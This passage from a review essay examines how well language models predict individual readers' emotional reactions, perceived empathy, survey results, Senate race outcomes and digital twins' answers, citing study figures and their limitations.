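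Hu and Collier then asked seven models to predict 579 arousal ratings that 30 of the readers had given on a scale from 1 to 7. Without information about the reader, most models came within one point of the actual rating more than 70% of the time. Hu and Collier caution that always guessing the average would probably do about as well. Even with a profile of the reader, every model was exactly right less than 40% of the time. The best result came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, when it was given the profile and 32 of the person's earlier ratings. It was exactly right 44.4% of the time and missed by 0.78 points on average. Predictions were worse with four earlier ratings than with none. Past reactions help, but it takes a good number of them to gain a few percentage points, and a sender will rarely have any.

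A newer model also did poorly on harder material. All 36 of Yang and colleagues' readers had rated every text, so the researchers could pick out texts that people with different personalities reacted to differently. They grouped the readers by personality and kept 413 texts for which each group clearly enough favoured some emotions over others. GPT-5.1 picked the right emotion from seven options 29% of the time without any personality information, 27% with a personality profile, and 31% with a profile and instructions to reason step by step. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time. The differences between the model's three scores are too small to show that it could use the profile to tell one kind of reader from another. When allowed two guesses, it was right about half the time.

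The test was deliberately hard, and its answer key was unreliable. Some groups had only three or four members, and a group could count as agreeing even if only half its members named the same emotion, so no model could have scored close to 100%. Still, these were the cases where knowing the reader should have made a difference.

Together, these results limit what we can conclude from the high correlations found by Ogg and colleagues. A model can probably tell which of several drafts the average reader will find most pleasant, if the drafts differ enough. The correlations don't show that it can tell how a particular reader will feel, and for arousal the evidence suggests that it can't.

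### Which reply will people find empathic?

Suppose someone writes that they are lonely, and someone else has to choose between two replies. The task is to predict whether each reply will make the lonely person feel understood, which researchers call perceived empathy.

Language models are good at writing empathic replies. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite a pooled analysis of 19 comparisons in which people rated models' replies about half a standard deviation more empathic than human ones. Their own study suggests that models manage this by using a template. Most of the models' replies restate what the person said, tell them their feelings are valid, and move on to advice and information. The full pattern fitted 83% to 90% of the replies in their first sample and 60% to 83% in a second. Because most people like this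 template, a model can use it successfully without predicting how a particular person will react.

Something similar may explain the results of *Empathy on Demand* (2026), in which people read descriptions of verbal harassment and rated replies to them. The models' replies averaged 4.95 for how well they took the other person's perspective, compared with 4.23 for human experts' replies. But the raters were judging replies to a scenario, not to harassment they had just experienced.

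Models are also good at predicting which reply onlookers will prefer. *HEART* (2026) used 300 conversations in which one person was seeking emotional support. People and models each saw two replies to the same conversation and picked the better one. Across 1,125 comparisons, the models agreed with the human judges 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the human judges agreed with one another (79.5%). When people had no clear favourite, the models' agreement with them fell to 61.3%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. When models and people disagreed, the models more often favoured warm, generic replies.

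In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and models rate 200 conversations. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another (0.58). These raters were all onlookers, and the person who asked for support may judge the conversation differently.

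In one of the datasets, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Across six of the questions, the experts' agreement with those people was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for untrained crowd workers. On whether a reply would make the person feel understood, the model's agreement was 0.53 with the experts but just 0.06 with the crowd workers. It had therefore learned to judge like the group whose ratings were further from the recipients' own. Kumar and colleagues offer a less troubling explanation for the crowd workers' higher agreement with support seekers, which is that both groups rate generously, so their ratings look alike without reflecting the same judgement. Their data cannot settle whether this explanation is right, but matching experts is clearly not enough to show that a model can predict what recipients feel.

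In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers talked to chatbots about real topics from their work or private lives and rated the empathy of the replies they got. A language model then read 672 of the conversations and predicted the ratings. It chose the right one of five levels 48.7% of the time, and the rank correlation between its predictions and the ratings was 0.37. Predicting a rating is harder than picking the better of two replies, so asking recipients instead of onlookers does not explain the whole gap between these figures and those in *HEART*. But the participants' explanations of their ratings often referred to expectations that neither a person nor a model could have known from the transcript.

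How people react to a text depends a lot on who is reading it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), differences between raters explained 27% of the variance in how much understanding people saw in a text, while differences between the texts explained 22%. By the formula above, predictions based only on the text can be expected to have a correlation of at most 0.46 with individual ratings. People who were optimistic about AI gave higher ratings.

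Perceived empathy may also be the wrong thing to predict if the aim is to help. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise, designed to show different amounts of empathy. It concluded that users may have trouble telling the levels apart but still benefit from more empathy.

### Distress after a real message

Few studies measure how distressed people are after receiving a real message, which is what a sender worried about hurting someone most needs to know. Hu and Collier used real news posts, but they paid people to look at them, and the posts were not addressed to anyone in particular. Suh and colleagues recorded people's emotional state before and after they received real replies, but the model's task was to predict empathy. Studying reactions to a text from an employer, a doctor or a former partner would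 require asking recipients, and such messages are private.

Success with ordinary messages is weak evidence about this case, because a good forecast of the average reaction can miss the few people who are badly upset. Simulating many readers might not reveal them either, if the simulated answers are as uniform as those Ogg and colleagues got.

A model's forecast may also depend on whether the question is in the first or third person. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had models rate emotional situations both ways. They rated a distressing situation as less unpleasant, less unfair and less effortful when it was happening to somebody else. A prompt that asks "How will she feel when she reads this?" may therefore produce a milder forecast than one that tells the model it has received the message. Ratings from real recipients would be needed to tell which forecast is more accurate.

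## Predicting how a population will answer survey questions

Survey totals ought to be easier to predict than one reader's distress. If a model wrongly puts one person in favour of a tax and another against it, the two mistakes cancel out in the total. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a test of whether digital twins can reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded that the twins "do a poor job of estimating the public mood".

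The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports, among other problems, that the simulated samples showed some answers as nearly universal when they were not. As in the earlier flu-shot example, this can happen when each twin gives the most likely answer for its profile. The wrong guesses then all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

Pew has a stake in this question because its work depends on interviewing people. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Still, Pew's conclusion is similar to what others have found with different systems.

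### A system built to do well

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an even more direct interest in simulated surveys failing. But Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could. They had a practical reason to try, since only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans now respond when a pollster calls or texts.

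Their system, THESEUS, starts with 1,000 records of adult citizens from American census data, which supply each simulated person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. It adds facts about each person's area, such as how it voted in 2020. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews then assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a source of news. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, reads this profile and gives a probability for each possible answer, for example a 65% chance of approving of the president. The researchers then weight the simulated people to match the population and average the probabilities.

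THESEUS was tested on 16 questions that Verasight had also asked real people. Its average error was 6.6 percentage points, but the error varied a lot between questions. The table gives nine of the results.

| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress people would vote for | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skilled workers | 4.1 |
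| Whether the military operation in Iran was a good use of tax money | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Choosing between tax cuts, social spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

These errors are averages over the answer options, so the largest error on a question is bigger than the table suggests. The deportation question had three options: support, oppose and don't know. Predicted and real shares both add up to 100%, so the overestimates and underestimates must be equal in total. With three options, one option must therefore account for all of the overestimate or all of the underestimate. Its error is half of the total, or 3 × 9.2 / 2 = 13.8 points. By the same calculation, the largest error on presidential approval was about 3 points.

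Chance alone also puts a real poll of 1,000 people off by about 1.3 points on average, for an answer that half the population would give. Morris and colleagues measured this error by repeatedly drawing random samples of 1,000 people from their real interviews. On the first two questions in the table, THESEUS was nearly as accurate as a real poll of that size, a result they call "genuinely impressive".

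The model had some help from its prompt, which included guidance on how often people say "don't know", such as 2% to 5% on presidential approval and 18% to 35% on obscure policies. It also helped that the interviews used to assign party and past vote came from the same panel that supplied the correct answers, although the model never saw those answers. A very simple baseline for presidential approval is to copy the latest published poll, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that there are already plenty of those polls.

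### Why familiar questions are easy and new ones are hard

Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval. The news articles and web pages used to train language models include many of these results, along with a lot of writing about who approves and who doesn't. A model can get close to the right overall approval rate by reproducing a figure much like those in its training data.

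No such figure exists for a new question. The strike in Venezuela took place after GPT-5.4's training data ended. The survey question gave the model the basic facts about the strike, but not how much attention the news had received. In Verasight's first study, which used the older GPT-4o-mini, the simulated sample missed Trump's approval by about 4 points. On a question about limiting local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, it put the wrong side in the lead and almost never answered "don't know".

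*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on questions that went beyond politics. Pollsters and market researchers submitted the questions, 2,000 Americans answered them, and GPT-5.2 answered as each of those people. Its average error over 52 single-answer questions was 14.5 points.

The model did only slightly better than predicting 0% for every answer option. The 52 questions had 305 options between them, so about 17% of people chose the average option (52 × 100 / 305). Predicting 0% for every option would therefore have been off by about 17 points on average.

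The model did even worse on questions that allowed several answers, which Morris and Leff left out of the average. It never chose 24 of the 77 options on those questions, including one that 40% of people had picked.

Among the single-answer questions, the average error was smallest for politics (12.1 points) and largest for health care (23.4 points). But familiarity doesn't explain all of the differences. One of the smallest errors, 3.8 points, was for interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park, on which there is presumably little polling. But the profiles stated how each person had voted in 2024, which is a strong predictor of whether they would want to go. The error was 30 points for people's own experiences of inadequate medical care. Plenty has been written about bad medical care, but someone's age, income and vote are poor predictors of whether they have received it.

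Morris and Leff conclude that a simulated sample can succeed only if the model has information about how different groups feel about the subject and the groups differ in predictable ways. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found something similar with Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Several models got much of the order of age and education groups right on broad attitudes to AI, but attitudes to specific uses of AI at work were particularly hard to reproduce. Even where the order was right, the percentages could be far from the survey's.

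A question about how people will react to a draft message is new in the first sense, because nobody has published the answers. How hard the answers are to predict probably depends on the second condition. Reactions to a campaign leaflet may differ by party, which a profile can include, but reactions to a letter from a hospital may depend on what happened to each person there, which the sender's profile of them may well leave out.

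Morris and Leff's results also seem to conflict with Pew's in one respect, but the two findings are compatible. Pew found that simulated samples made some answers look nearly universal, whereas Morris and Leff report that their model made common answers too rare and rare answers too common. They base this on a line fitted through their results, in which predicted support rises by only 0.82 points for each additional point of real support. But inaccurate predictions flatten such a line even when they are as extreme as the real percentages, because some of the extreme predictions are for the wrong answers. The slope therefore doesn't show that the model avoided extreme percentages.

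### What the vendors claim

Companies that sell simulated respondents report much better figures. StatSocial says in *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* that its digital twins have an average error of 3.3 points against published results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen. It puts the error of ordinary online panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, at 5 to 6 points. Its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) says the twins came within 0.7 points of each candidate's share of the 2024 popular vote.

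StatSocial attributes this accuracy to building each twin on observed behaviour. That may help, but the published results were probably also in the language model's training data, and by 2026 many articles had reported the result of the 2024 election. These figures therefore can't show how well the twins would do on a question nobody has asked before.

Firms that supply human participants tend to reach the opposite conclusion. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a test in which Prolific, an online survey platform, compared 996 Americans with simulated respondents. Some of the simulated respondents had no profile, and others had a profile and an interview transcript. Prolific's researchers recommended simulation for exploratory work that only needs the direction of an answer, but advised against substituting it for measurement.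 Both sides have a commercial interest in the result, so the most useful tests are ones where the correct answer did not exist when the model made its prediction.

### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested this kind of prediction on the American elections of November 2026. The company created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races, and GPT-6-sol, a newer OpenAI model, estimated how likely each of them was to vote for each party. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. They later compared the forecasts, and the polling averages from the day of the freeze, with preliminary results.

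| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin (root mean square error) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does. Part of it comes from the lean that all the forecasts share, and the rest from misses that differ from state to state:

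(root mean square error)² = (average lean)² + (state-to-state error)²

The state-to-state error is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and about 5.1 points for the polls. Without the shared lean, the gap between the two methods would have been about 0.9 points instead of 1.9. Nobody could have removed the lean in advance, because it became visible only when the votes were counted.

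The polls did better than the simulation, but they correctly predicted only one more winner, and 14 races are too few to say how much better polls would be in general. The simulation also relied on human data, because Verasight had adjusted its simulated population to match the 2024 results and Pew's 2026 figures on party membership. There would be better evidence that the language model adds something if the simulation beat a forecast made without one, such as each state's 2024 result shifted by the national change in the polls.

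Verasight calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario for the method", because people's votes closely follow their party and much has been written about elections.

### Why more simulated people do not help

Using THESEUS, Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, much as a pollster might interview more people to get a more precise result. This reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

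The reason is that a simulated total contains two kinds of error. One is random and comes from which profiles happen to be in the sample and how each answer happens to turn out. The other is shared, because the same model answers for everyone. If b is the shared error, s is the standard deviation of individual answers and N is the number of simulated people, the typical error of the total is about

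√(b² + s²/N)

Suppose the model overstates support for a policy by 6 points and its yes-or-no answers split evenly, so s is 50 points. With 500 simulated people, the typical error is √(36 + 5), or 6.4 points. With 5,000, it is √(36 + 0.5), or 6.0 points. It is still 6.0 with a million. The larger sample reduced THESEUS's error even less, probably because THESEUS averages probabilities, which vary less than yes-or-no answers.

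Real polls also have shared errors, as their lean in the Senate races shows. The people who agree to be interviewed may differ from those who refuse, and interviewing more people who agree does not fix that. But each additional interview adds new information about what somebody thinks, which an additional simulated respondent does not.

Using a different model may not help. When Morris and colleagues combined GPT's answers with those of Claude, Anthropic's model, the overall error hardly changed, which suggests that the two models make similar mistakes. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the simulated people all moved towards the national picture in the briefing. Having the model reason step by step about each person cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Asking the model directly for the national percentages and moving the simulated answers part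 of the way towards them also helped, particularly on recent events.

Some of the shared error arises before the language model answers any questions. THESEUS assigned its simulated people traits such as party and past vote, and the totals for those traits were off by about 3.6 points on average. Morris and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.0 points to the language model. This split is approximate because errors at one stage can offset errors at another.

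### Repeating a survey and getting the same wrong answer

Someone with no human answers to check a simulation against might run it several times and trust the results if they agree. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues tested whether that trust would be justified. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary on a German research centre's blog, describes their study. They ran a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat three times, a week apart, with a new sample of people each time, and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen, a Chinese model.

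How consistent the simulated respondents' answers were between survey waves depended on how the respondents were created. When a single prompt produced a whole batch, the results passed 59% of the consistency checks. Creating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. Creating a varied set of personas first and then expanding it into a larger sample raised it to 86%, almost the same as the 87% for real people.

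Agreement with the human answers improved much less, staying below 0.50 under nearly all conditions, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Better methods mainly made the simulated samples more consistent with each other. A market researcher who got three nearly identical results in three weeks would have had no warning that they differed from what customers think.

### The right average with the wrong spread

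*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce both the average and the spread of people's answers. It used an unpublished 2010 survey about instant noodles in South Korea, to avoid the risk that the models had already seen the answers. Respondents saw 12 promotions, with four types of offer for each of three brands. They said whether they would buy any noodles, and if so, which brand and how many packs. Ten models then answered the same questions using profiles that matched the makeup of the human sample.

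A baseline that gave the overall human purchase rate for every promotion predicted whether people would buy anything more accurately than any of the ten models did, with an error of 1.3 percentage points. Four of the models predicted a purchase every time and were off by only 4.8 points, because about 95% of people said they would buy.

The models did much better at predicting the choice of brand. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, missed the brands' shares by 5.5 points on average, compared with 18 for the same kind of baseline. Its predictions correlated with the real shares at 0.96. The prompt stated which brand had the offer, and people often choose that brand, so their choices were probably easier to predict. Still, the model predicted how choices would shift from one promotion to the next without access to the data.

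For the number of packs, Moon and colleagues used the same kind of distance between distributions as Kolluri and colleagues, measured in packs (lower is better). The best model on this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 1.47. The baseline scored 0.64, less than half that distance, even though it used the same overall distribution of human answers for every promotion. It did have the advantage of being built from real answers to the same survey.

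The average quantities Gemini predicted still correlated with the real ones at 0.77 across the 12 promotions. A shop could have used its predictions to help choose a promotion, but they would have been a poor guide to how many customers would buy one pack and how many would buy ten.

Moon and colleagues also found that asking the models to reason before answering made their distributions less realistic, whereas step-by-step reasoning had produced the largest improvement in Verasight's political survey. An instruction that improves predictions in one survey can evidently worsen them in another. The two studies used different models, questions and scores, so they don't show which of these differences matters.

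## Predicting how one particular person will answer

Errors in predicting individuals can cancel out in a survey total, but not when a message has only one reader. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a letter would upset 20% of people of the reader's age, sex and education. A hospital that sends it to 1,000 such people can prepare for about 200 upset patients, but someone who sends it to one person can't tell from that estimate whether that person will be upset. A more specific prediction requires information about how the reader differs from similar people in ways that matter for this message.

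Digital twins are meant to supply that knowledge. Two large studies have compared twins with the people they copy and reached conclusions that seem almost opposite.

### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They gave all of a person's answers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and had it answer new questions as that person. The new questions came from 19 preregistered studies (the researchers had filed their plans in advance). In these studies, 1,784 of the same people answered questions on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

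The accuracy score, which Kolluri and colleagues used for individuals, is 1 minus the average miss as a share of the scale. The table also shows the typical miss converted to a seven-point scale.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Miss on a seven-point scale | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.5 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 | 0.145 |
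| Nothing | 0.734 | 1.6 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 2.2 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. The difference between the full twins and the demographic versions was not statistically significant. Hundreds of extra answers per person improved the typical prediction by about a hundredth of a point on a seven-point scale.

The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers than others also gave higher answers. It improved more clearly, but 0.20 is low. If the answers follow bell curves, comparing the answers of two randomly chosen people's twins would correctly show which person gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the correlation has nothing to do with the person, since the model given no information about anyone reached 0.08 because participants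 sometimes saw different versions of a question.

The correlation can rise while the accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. The model might predict 3 for both from demographics, and 3 and 5 from the full record. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. On the actual question, using the full record instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

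Changing the model didn't help much. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Google's Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Correlations were lower than average for political questions, for questions where one answer looks more socially acceptable, and for positive or negative evaluations, which include many reactions to a message.

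### Too generic, too stereotyped and too rational

The paper describes five ways in which twins misrepresent people. The two that matter least here are a tendency to be less accurate for some groups and a lean towards views that favour both people and technology.

Peng and colleagues call one of these insufficient individuation. A twin's answer was typically closer to the model's generic answer, which it gives when it has no information about the person, than to the person's own answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the twin's answer was on average about 18 points from the generic answer and 25 points from the person's. For instance, if the generic answer is 40 and the person's answer is 83, the twin's might be 58, which is closer to the person's answer than the generic one is but still 25 points too low.

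Stereotyping means the twin relies too much on demographics. The twins' answers differed by only 13 points, on average, from those the model gave when it had just the 14 demographic facts. If a churchgoing conservative has unusual views on taxes, the twin may still answer a new question about taxes much as it would for any other churchgoing conservative.

These distances alone don't prove that the twins made poor use of what they knew. Real answers contain a lot that nobody could predict, so even the best possible forecast can be closer to a generic answer than to what the person says. If predictions have a correlation of r with the real answers, the ones with the smallest squared error follow the rule

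spread of predictions = r × spread of real answers

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. That is a clear flaw in a simulated crowd, but not necessarily in predictions about individuals. If predictions correlate with people's answers at only 0.2, the most accurate ones vary only a fifth as much as the answers do.

A better test is to compare the twins with another method that uses the same 500 answers. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on up to 650 people's answers to the very question it had to predict, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. The personal records apparently contained little that was relevant to the new questions. By this comparison, the twins did fairly well. They were given nobody's answers to the question, yet they matched the correlation of a program trained on about 180 people. In accuracy, they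 matched a program trained on only about 75.

Hyper-rationality is the tendency of twins to answer as if they were better informed and more calculating than the people they copy. On questions with a correct answer, such as those about marketplace fees and surcharges, the twins tended to answer perfectly, unlike the people. A company that asks a twin whether a customer will understand the charges on a bill may therefore get an overly reassuring answer. In a newly designed experiment, the twins also failed to show a default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. They showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment, probably because the result was in the model's training data.

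### Two hours of conversation

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is more encouraging. The 2024 version used GPT-4o, and the version that replaced it in November 2026 used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking with each of 1,052 American adults about their life story, family, work, health, money and politics. The participants then completed a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

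The main test covered 150 survey questions. The researchers had removed 27 others because the interview asked nearly the same thing. Unlike the score Peng and colleagues used, accuracy here means choosing exactly the option the person chose.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
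| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, after fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing the 72.8% accuracy by test-retest agreement, the rate at which people repeat their own answers, gives 92%, but always guessing the most common answer scores 75% by the same calculation. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and test-retest agreement a method closes. In raw accuracy, the gap is 20.2 percentage points. The combined interview and survey answers close 13.5 points of it, or two thirds, while demographics close about a twentieth.

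Park and colleagues raised accuracy further by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.5-27B. But they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on, and someone sending a new message doesn't have such answers. Fine-tuning on demographics alone reached only 62.2% accuracy.

Interviews improve predictions partly because they contain some of the answers. Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts of 200 participants for each answer, and rated 10.5% of the answers as stated outright and 41.4% as either stated or implied. For example, if a man mentions that he has been on disability benefits for 17 years, this implies that he has no supervisor at work. Facts about people's lives came up far more often than political attitudes, which transcripts stated only 2% of the time. But the interviews also improved predictions by about 5 points on questions that the transcript neither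 answered nor clearly hinted at.

An interview much shorter than two hours would have been enough. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript, leaving roughly 1,300 of the participant's words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary of the interview reached 68.7%. The paragraphs people wrote about themselves predicted their answers no better than demographics did. They were much shorter, and people used them to introduce themselves, so they rarely touched on the survey's subjects.

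Richer information didn't improve predictions of people's choices in the games, such as one where the player decides how much of a sum of money to give to somebody else. With every choice converted to a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were off by 0.27 on average and those from interview and survey by 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

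Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulated people. Another holds shares in Simile, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. They report that they designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed.

### Eight distortions, and how much richer data removed

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions that earlier studies had found in simulated samples. The last column shows how much of the gap between the demographic simulation and real people disappeared when the model had the interview and survey answers.

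| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages (gap in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong distribution of answers (distance in answer options) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely related (average correlation between two questions, ignoring sign) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
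| Attitudes collapsing onto one dimension (share of variance it explains) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting (average correlation of attitudes with ideology, ignoring sign) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated effects in experiments (multiple of the real effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality in the games (lean towards the choice that earns most) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

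The median share of a distortion removed was 53.5%, or 69% with fine-tuning. None of the distortions disappeared. Hyper-rationality didn't shrink, and the fine-tuned model replaced it with the opposite error, predicting that people would be more generous than they are.

The three distortions in the middle of the table can mislead someone writing to a single reader. Real people's attitudes are only loosely related to their ideology, with an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.57 in the demographic simulation. A model told that a reader is conservative will therefore tend to predict conservative views on nearly everything, and it will be wrong about a conservative who wants stricter gun laws. With the interview and survey answers, the correlation falls to 0.38, which is still well above the real one.

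### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gupta (2026) wrote in the Science News article *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they copy. Two months later, Park and colleagues reported that their richest simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found the opposite, that twins are closer to a generic answer than to the person.

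Some of the disagreement comes from measuring correlation in two different ways. Suppose Ana answers three questions with 5, 3 and 1, Ben answers them with 4, 3 and 2, and a simulation predicts 4.5, 3 and 1.5 for both. From question to question, the simulated answers change in proportion to each person's real answers, so the correlation within each person is 1. But because the simulated answers are the same for Ana and Ben, they don't predict how the two differ. Peng and colleagues computed correlations across people, one question at a time, whereas Park and colleagues computed their headline correlations for personality and the games within each person, across traits or games.

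The supplement to that paper reports both kinds of correlation. For simulations based on the interview, the correlations for personality traits are 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people. For the games, they are 0.48 and 0.11. The correlation of 0.11 is lower than the average Peng and colleagues found, and it helps explain why knowing more about people didn't improve predictions of their choices. With a correlation that low, the simulated choices should have varied only about a tenth as much as real ones, but they varied about half as much, so most of the differences between the simulated players were errors.

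This doesn't explain the survey results. On questions with ordered answers, the combined simulations had a correlation of 0.64 across people, compared with 0.76 when people answered the questions again themselves. Both figures estimate the correlation between the opinions underlying the answers, which usually makes them higher than an ordinary correlation, but 0.64 is still far above 0.20.

On the survey, GPT-4o was 56.2% accurate when given a person's demographics and 68.3% accurate when given their interview and survey data. Opus 5.5, a newer model, was 60.4% and 72.8% accurate. It was about four points better with either kind of information, but knowing more about the person improved accuracy by about 12 points for both models.

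The similarity between the test questions and the information the model already had matters more. When Park and colleagues predicted an answer from the survey, the model could see the person's other answers to it. To predict someone's view of sex before marriage, it had their view of sex between teenagers. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, wrote new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and online targeting. The survey answers were more predictable from what the researchers knew, even with conventional programs. In the study by Park and colleagues, a program trained on other people's answers reached 72.6%, as good as the combined simulation, while the one Peng and colleagues trained never became very accurate.

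*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an earlier test in which twins built from Twin-2K-500 predicted held-back answers with 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the test-retest benchmark. That test did not compare the twins with predictions from demographics alone. When Peng and colleagues added that comparison and asked the same panel about new things, most of the apparent advantage of a rich personal record disappeared.

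Accuracy also depends on the kind of outcome. Jia and Sharma built twins from the Dutch panel, and these matched overall answers best on subjects tied to stable attributes and values. A reaction to a message is often not stable in this sense, because the message may change what the person thinks.

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference directly with 54 people whom a chatbot had interviewed about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning. GPT-4o correctly inferred people's current beliefs from their interviews 74.7% of the time. It also predicted their opinions after they were given new information, for example that cameras would keep footage for only two days. These predictions were right 63.1% of the time, even though any within two points on a ten-point scale counted as correct. People matched their own earlier answers about 85% of the time on both tasks, but only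 13 people supplied that benchmark.

Giving the models more of the interview raised their accuracy on current beliefs by up to 5 points, but changed their accuracy on new opinions by at most one point. When the interview and the question were about different topics, such as healthcare and news about cameras, GPT-4o's scores fell to 58.6% and 44.6%.

The evidence can't fully separate the last two explanations, because the studies by Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, and often about reactions to something people had just seen. Both explanations suggest caution about a draft message, because it is new and the sender wants to know how the reader will react to it.

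### What a sender can expect

Most senders know far less about a reader than either research team did. Given only a few demographic facts, Opus 5.5 beat guessing the most common answer by about one percentage point on the General Social Survey. Such facts improved GPT-4.1's predictions about as little, compared with having no information about the person. For a sender with so little information, a forecast about "the recipient" is better read as a forecast about a typical person who fits that description.

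Companies often have more data about a person, such as purchase records or answers to past surveys. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published research has lacked digital twins built from such data, so their accuracy is largely unknown. A friend or colleague may have years of messages from the reader. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could use a person's writing to answer a personality questionnaire as that person would. In many set-ups, the answers stayed close to the average person's or to the model's default. GPT-4 did better, but only for some traits.

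A person's earlier reactions to similar messages are more useful. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 young American smokers who were trying to quit or planned to. Each had used five-point scales to rate ten messages meant to help them quit. The models were given a person's profile and their ratings of seven messages, and predicted their ratings of the other three. The best predictions were exactly right 49% of the time for the quality of the content, 45% for help in coping with cravings and 49% for help in quitting. Without the earlier ratings, no model was exactly right more than 39% of the time, even with 23 facts about the person.

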